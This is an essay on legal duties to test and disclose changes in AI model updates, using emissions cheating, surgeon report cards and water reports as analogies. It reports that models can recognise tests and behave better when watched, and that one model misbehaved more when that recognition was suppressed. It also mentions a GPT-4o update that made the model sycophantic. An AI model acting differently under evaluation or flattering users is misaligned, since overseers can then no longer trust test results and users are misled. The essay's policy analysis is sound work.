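Volkswagen deliberately equipped its diesel cars with software that recognized official emissions tests and switched on the full pollution controls only during those tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars with portable measuring equipment. An AI model can learn to recognize tests during training, even if nobody at the company writes software for that purpose.

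Developers can reduce the problem by replaying real conversations, which models rarely suspect of being tests, and by checking their results against live use. They should also report how often each version mentioned being tested. That share is a minimum, since a model may suspect a test without writing it down. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal activity linked to recognizing tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved more in some tests. Running tests with and without such suppression would help show how far to trust a good score, but this requires access to the model's internals.

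### Re-testing, penalties and whistleblowers

Registered tests and retained versions are useful only if someone might check them. An inspector could re-run a random sample instead of repeating all 200 tests. If a developer has misreported 10 results, a random sample of 20 tests has about a 66% chance of including at least one of them. If the developer has misreported only one, the chance is 10%.

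A company that expects to be caught one time in ten has a reason to cheat unless the penalty is more than ten times what it gains. SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but its extra duties apply to companies with revenue above $500 million, so a single penalty can't exceed 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. A penalty based on revenue, or a ban on selling the updated model, would deter these companies more. Regulators can also make penalties more predictable. EPA staff, for example, use the *Interim Consolidated Enforcement Response and Penalty Policy* (2025) to calculate what penalties to seek for violations of chemical rules.

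Penalties for false statements must allow for honest mistakes. For example, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a negative one in a February 2026 risk report. The California Legislature exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. But a good-faith defense should not cover a developer that never ran the required tests.

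It can be hard to hold individuals responsible. Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. Less than a tenth of that was a criminal penalty, and most was compensation for airlines. The only person prosecuted was the chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him. Requiring a named executive to sign each report, after documented checks, would at least make it clearer who knew what.

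Employees are often the only people who know that a company dropped a test or rewrote the purpose of an update. TSCA forbids employers from punishing workers who help enforce it. SB 53 protects certain AI safety staff, but mostly when they report catastrophic risks or violations of that law. An engineer who revealed that an update had made a chatbot flatter its users would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. Hiding such a change generally isn't illegal now, but a disclosure duty would make it illegal, so the whistleblower law would protect that engineer. The disclosure law should also void contracts that discourage employees from speaking out. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements said departing employees could lose their vested equity if they criticized the company.

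### What METR's review could and couldn't establish

In an August 2026 report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of mid-July. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed that conclusion for METR in October. The review is a useful test of outside scrutiny because METR used the internal version of the report, which included material the public couldn't read.

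They agreed with it as a best guess, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that readers of the public version couldn't see led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have concluded.

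However, the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's report. They could judge whether its evidence supported its conclusion, but not whether Anthropic had left something out of the internal version too. They couldn't describe the withheld examples well enough for others to judge them. Anthropic could also veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say none of their conclusions changed. But readers have to trust that the reviewers didn't soften anything in advance.

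More access helped METR in November, when it studied research speed after eleven weeks of work inside the company. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Even then, Anthropic controlled what METR could examine. Midway through, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

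An outside evaluation can also include little independent testing. In its pre-release assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran only a few tests itself. Anthropic could review and edit the text of the assessment.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that in October Anthropic gave six METR staff roughly the same access to its systems as its own risk team, and no longer had a veto over their published risk analysis. That answers part of the criticism, but the access is still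 voluntary. METR has also been willing to publish unwelcome findings, which makes it more of a check than Gyges suggests. A legal duty should give reviewers the same access by right, let them choose what to examine, and have someone other than the developer select them.

### Tactics that remain hard to stop

Fixed baselines and cumulative comparisons can largely stop developers from splitting updates or choosing a flattering comparison, because an inspector can check the arithmetic. Proving that a developer chose not to look for a behavior change is much harder. A required list of tests covers only the behaviors that the people who wrote it thought of. If a company suspects a problem outside that list, it can discuss the problem without writing anything down and assign its engineers to something else, so an inspector would find no abandoned test in the logs.

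Private trial runs are hard to stop for a similar reason. Developers test models constantly while building them, so they usually have some idea how a new version will perform before they register anything. Registering earlier would help, but developers can't sensibly choose every test before they know what they are building.

Redaction for security will also leave some disputes that the public can't settle. If a developer says that a figure would help attackers, only someone who has seen the figure can judge that claim, and that person can't fully explain the decision. The problem of models recognizing tests may get worse as models improve, and a developer can benefit from it without doing anything dishonest. For now, monitoring real use is the best check on a good test score, though it finds problems only after users have encountered them.

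## Costs of the duty and its effect on safety work

A disclosure duty could discourage updates that make models safer. Suppose a developer finds that its chatbot sometimes helps people write scam emails. A filter would stop most of this but would also block some harmless questions about banking. Under the duty, the developer would have to measure how many harmless questions the filter blocks and publish the number. It could avoid the work and the bad publicity by leaving the chatbot as it is.

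AI reporting rules are too new to show whether developers would behave this way. The closest evidence comes from heart surgery. In the early 1990s two US states began publishing how many patients died after bypass operations, and skeptics warned that surgeons would turn away the sickest patients.

### Report cards for heart surgeons

In December 1990, New York published each hospital's death rate after bypass surgery, and in 1992 it added rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania published both in November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how sick the patients were, but surgeons examining a patient could see signs of illness that the data didn't include. They could therefore improve their scores by declining patients who were sicker than the data showed. Even a surgeon who trusted the adjustment might worry that a few unlucky deaths would ruin their reputation.

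Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, used records from Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans, to compare trends in the two states with trends elsewhere from 1987 to 1994. They studied patients who had bypass surgery and everyone who went to the hospital with a heart attack. The heart attack group included people whom surgeons had turned away, who would be missing from a study of surgery patients alone.

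Bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania became healthier as a group. Hospital spending on them in the year before surgery, a rough measure of how sick they already were, fell by 4% to 5% relative to other states. It did not fall for heart attack patients as a whole. Heart attack patients had slightly more bypass operations than before, and all the extra operations were on people who had not been in the hospital the previous year.

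Sicker patients were less likely to get angioplasty, in which a doctor opens a blocked artery with a small balloon, and the share who returned to the hospital with heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points, on a base of 9.4%. Their death rate rose by 0.8 points in one version of the analysis and didn't change significantly in another. One benefit of the report cards was that more of the severely ill patients went to teaching hospitals. Dranove and colleagues still concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in their first few years, but cautioned that the long-run benefits could be large.

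#### Studies that disagree

Other researchers had judged New York's program a great success. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which the adjusted death rate after bypass surgery fell from 4.17% to 2.45% between 1989 and 1992. Dranove and colleagues also found fewer deaths when they looked only at people who had the operation, but they attribute this to surgeons picking healthier patients.

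Reviews of the wider evidence are more favorable. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes* (Campanella, Vukovic and colleagues, 2016) collected 27 studies from several areas of medicine and pooled ten of them. The risk of death was 15% lower with public reporting (95% confidence interval 8% to 21%), although results varied widely. About half of the 27 studies compared the same hospitals before and after reporting began, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway.

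One of the studies followed bypass surgery in Ontario, where hospitals first received confidential report cards and the province later made them public. Deaths within 30 days fell by 29% after the confidential reports began and didn't fall further after publication. The result suggests that measuring outcomes can help even without publicity, though the easiest improvements may have come first.

Leivaditis and colleagues conclude that public reporting has brought modest improvements and that its most consistently documented side effect is reluctance to treat risky patients. New York published results only for bypass operations. In one survey, 66% of the state's heart surgeons said they would be less likely to operate on a high-risk bypass patient than on an equally risky patient with a torn aorta.

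In 2006, New York tried to fix the problem by excluding patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts suddenly can't pump enough blood, from its published death rates for angioplasty. According to Healio's *Change in public reporting standards may lead to greater use of PCI* (2016), these patients then became 28% more likely to get the procedure, compared with 9% in other states. Their risk of dying in the hospital fell by 24%, compared with 9% elsewhere. New York's doctors still performed angioplasty on a smaller share of these patients than doctors in the comparison states did.

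A second exemption, in 2010, covered some patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. Strom, McCabe and Waldo (2017), in *Management of Patients With Cardiac Arrest Complicating Myocardial Infarction in New York*, found no measurable effect. Before the exemption, cardiac arrest patients in New York were 21% less likely than those elsewhere to get angioplasty, and afterward they were 18% less likely.

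### Designing the duty so that it doesn't penalize safety fixes

The report cards counted deaths among patients surgeons treated but not among those they turned away. A disclosure duty would repeat this mistake if it counted the banking questions that a new filter blocks but not the scam emails that an unfiltered chatbot writes. To avoid this, developers should have to publish both rates for every major model on a fixed schedule, whether or not they have updated it. A developer that did nothing about scams would then have to publish how often its chatbot helps with them.

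Capability updates should be subject to the same duty as safety interventions. If only safety interventions triggered tests, developers would face extra paperwork only when they worked on safety. Such a rule would also miss most updates, since The Future Society found that fewer than one in twenty updates focused on safety. If every update triggers tests, a developer can add a filter to a planned release with little extra work, because it has to test that release anyway.

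Lawmakers could exempt safety updates from disclosure, much as New York exempted patients in shock, or at least set lighter requirements for them, as The Future Society suggests. But a developer can describe almost any update as a safety improvement, and its account of its motives is harder to check than a doctor's diagnosis of shock. An exemption would also hide any over-refusal that safety updates cause.

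Reporting benefits alongside harms would also reduce the deterrent. "The new filter blocks 2% of harmless banking questions" sounds like a failure by itself, but it sounds different if the report adds that the rate of help with scam emails fell from 30% to 5%. Omitting that benefit would make the report as one-sided as the analyses that Rascoff and Revesz criticized. Some deterrent would remain even with both numbers, because a hostile headline could still quote only the first.

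#### Urgent fixes

The duty could do more harm by delaying urgent fixes than by adding paperwork, so developers should be able to release an urgent fix, like OpenAI's stopgap prompt for GPT-4o, before they finish testing it. They should send a short notice the same day and report the test results within a week or so. Returning to an earlier version should need no new tests if the developer already has results for it.

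Some developers would be tempted to call every update urgent. The same-day notice should therefore name the harm that the fix is meant to stop, and the regulator should publish how often each developer uses the exception. If a developer misses the testing deadline, forcing it to withdraw the fix would bring back the original danger, so it would be better to block its next non-urgent update until it has finished the tests.

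Under these rules, developers would probably still skip some safety improvements, perhaps small ones whose benefit barely exceeds the cost of testing them. Lighter tests for small updates would make this less common.

### Drinking water reports

Disclosure has improved conduct in some industries. Since 1999, American water suppliers have had to give customers an annual report listing contaminants and any violations of drinking water standards. Those serving at least 10,000 people must mail it to every household, while smaller ones can post it in a public place and provide copies on request.

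Bennear and Olmstead examined Massachusetts in *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality* and in their full study, *The impacts of the "right to know"*, which covers 517 water systems from 1990 to 2003. Large suppliers had previously committed about one violation every two years. Mailing the reports cut their violations by 30% to 44%, and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%.

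Customers can't easily switch to another water supplier. Suppliers already had to report violations to the state, so they learned nothing new about themselves from the reports to customers. Bennear and Olmstead think the most likely explanation is that suppliers responded to political pressure, reducing violations to avoid the public complaints they expected.

A surgeon can improve their record by declining risky patients, but a water supplier can't do so by refusing to serve the houses with the worst pipes. An AI developer is somewhere in between, because it can decline to make a safety fix but can't easily stop users from asking difficult questions. Scheduled reports on every major model would put the developer closer to the water supplier's position.

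### Do people read long warnings?

Few people read the water reports. In the survey of 1,000 households covered by EPA's *Analysis and Findings of The Gallup Organization's Drinking Water Customer Satisfaction Survey* (2003), 37% of people remembered seeing a report and 29% had read one. Only 7% of the readers changed how they used tap water, which is about 2% of everyone surveyed. Many readers had no reason to change, since most of the country's water met federal standards.

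Length and wording may be part of the problem. Researchers at Virginia Tech (2016) found that a national sample of drinking water reports failed to communicate important information because of complicated language and data tables. Readers had to work out for themselves whether their water was safe to drink.

Yet violations fell in Massachusetts. A report can evidently change a company's behavior even if few customers read it, perhaps because the company worries about the few who do. This is a reason to publish detailed results about AI updates, though it doesn't suggest that ordinary users will protect themselves by reading them.

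Doctors face long lists of warnings. In a study summarized in Psychiatric News, Duke and colleagues used software to count the side effects on 5,602 drug labels. The average label listed about 70 and the longest listed 525, with 84 labels listing more than 300. Even a warning that regulators consider important may achieve little. The Duke-Margolis Center for Health Policy (2019) notes that the effect of a safety-related label change on prescribers and patients is often unclear.

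A full list of 200 tested behaviors would probably not help ordinary users much, which supports keeping the public warning to a sentence or two.

### What one report would cost

Much of the testing is cheap. The open-ended comparison by Pope and colleagues cost nine cents per hypothesis, or less than half a cent per pair of answers. The estimate below is based on a cost of one cent to produce and grade each reply, and it applies to a developer that already has its test questions.

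The other prices, $5 per task that a model carries out as an agent and $150 per hour of staff time, are assumptions. Staff would check the AI grader's work, investigate changes and write the report. The major release gets the full set of tests described in earlier sections, and the small update, such as an edit to a system prompt, gets a reduced set.

| Item | Major release | Small update |
|---|---|---|
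| Regression suite, both versions | 200 behaviors, 5,000 prompts each: $20,000 | 40 behaviors, 1,000 prompts each: $800 |
| Replayed conversations, both versions | 50,000: $1,000 | 5,000: $100 |
| Open-ended comparison | 200 hypotheses: $18 | 200 hypotheses: $18 |
| Retests, 5,000 fresh prompts each, both versions | 12 behaviors: $1,200 | 2 behaviors: $200 |
| Agent tasks, both versions | 1,000: $10,000 | 100: $1,000 |
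| Staff time | 400 hours: $60,000 | 16 hours: $2,400 |
| Total | About $92,000 | About $4,500 |

These totals could be far off. Both would roughly triple if each reply cost ten cents, as it might with long reasoning. They also leave out the cost of writing the test questions, keeping old versions available and paying for outside inspections.

A developer that made four major releases and 52 small updates a year would spend about $600,000 a year to comply. That is 0.12% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, the threshold for California's extra duties. If all 56 updates needed a full $92,000 report, the cost would be about $5.2 million. The reduced tests for small updates matter most for safety work, because many urgent fixes are small and a full report could cost more than the fix.

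Staff time is more than half of the cost in both columns. If small updates needed only reduced tests, the year's reports would take about 2,400 hours, slightly more than one full-time employee works in a year. If every update needed a full report, they would take more than 22,000 hours, many of them from people who could otherwise be making models safer.

### Industry's objection to fixed schedules

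*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, objects to a requirement in the EU's draft code of practice for developers to report every six months on whether their safety measures were adequate and whether they had followed them. It predicts that this would divert safety engineers and researchers "towards producing redundant documentation". It proposes that developers update their reports only when a model's risks shift significantly.

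The objection is fair when a developer must write a long report about a model that hasn't changed. The final code partly addresses this by letting developers skip some six-monthly updates. But developers can't report a shift they haven't noticed, and scheduled tests are one way to notice it. A reasonable compromise would keep the tests on a fixed schedule and, when they show no material change, let the developer file a one-page report with the scores attached.

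Industry groups still thought the code's third draft demanded too much. Twelve European digital associations called its reporting obligations too cumbersome, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. The appliedAI Institute warned that complying with the safety section would require significant money and staff, and asked the EU's AI Office to assess the continuing costs. That assessment would be more reliable than the estimate above.

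Others thought the same draft required too little. The Center for AI and Digital Policy complained that it "dramatically limits transparency requirements". The Future Society wants standardized public documentation of all model changes. By the estimate above, documenting every change would be manageable if most entries were short.

### Investors and the short fact sheet

Some investors would require much less disclosure. In *AI Model Facts*, published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Perault argues that disclosure rules hurt start-ups most, because a start-up may not even have a general counsel, while a large company has lawyers and policy staff. Penalties for mistakes make this worse, because a company must spend heavily to make sure every statement is correct.

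Perault proposes a brief fact sheet for each new base model. It might list the release date, training data cutoff, supported languages, company headquarters location, a link to the terms of service, and scores on standard benchmarks. The developer would revise it after learning that a material component had changed or was wrong. Companies that only fine-tune someone else's model would not have to publish one.

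The concern about start-ups is sound. A large developer would hardly notice the $600,000 a year, but it is 12% of revenue for a company that earns $5 million. The duty could apply only to companies above a certain number of users or amount of revenue, and standard forms would help those just above the threshold. ACT (2024), an association of app developers, asked for ready-made templates in its comments on the European code.

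The fact sheet itself would reveal few off-target changes. In April 2025, OpenAI could have filled in every field correctly without mentioning that GPT-4o had become sycophantic, unless one of the benchmarks measured sycophancy.

Perault also raises a constitutional objection. The First Amendment limits the US government's power to make companies speak, and courts most readily accept disclosure requirements that cover "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial information and are not too burdensome. A federal appeals court blocked one California law that made companies give opinions on risks to children, and another that made social media companies report on their content moderation policies. According to Perault, the court held in the first case that the First Amendment's limits can apply even to reports that only the government sees.

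A measured change in refusals is more factual than a prediction about future dangers. But some parts of a useful report require judgment, such as the suspected cause of a change or a ranking of changes by likely harm. An American law would be safer if it required the measurements and made the more debatable parts voluntary.

### What silence costs downstream developers

Downstream developers already run into problems when a supplier changes a model without telling them. The Future Society compares the danger to a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million computer systems. That is an extreme case, and more often engineers probably lose time working out why a product has started to behave differently.

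Suppose 1,000 companies build on a model, and each spends ten hours searching for an unannounced change. At $150 an hour, together they lose $1.5 million, over 300 times the estimated cost of reporting a small update. Even if a notice saved each company only one hour, together they would save $150,000.

Notices also take time to read. If each of the 1,000 companies spent ten minutes on each of 52 notices a year, the reading would cost about $1.3 million. Preventing one ten-hour search at each company would save more than that, but a developer could waste much of the benefit by sending long notices about trivial changes. Developers should list the products a change is likely to affect in the first line, so that companies without such products can stop reading.
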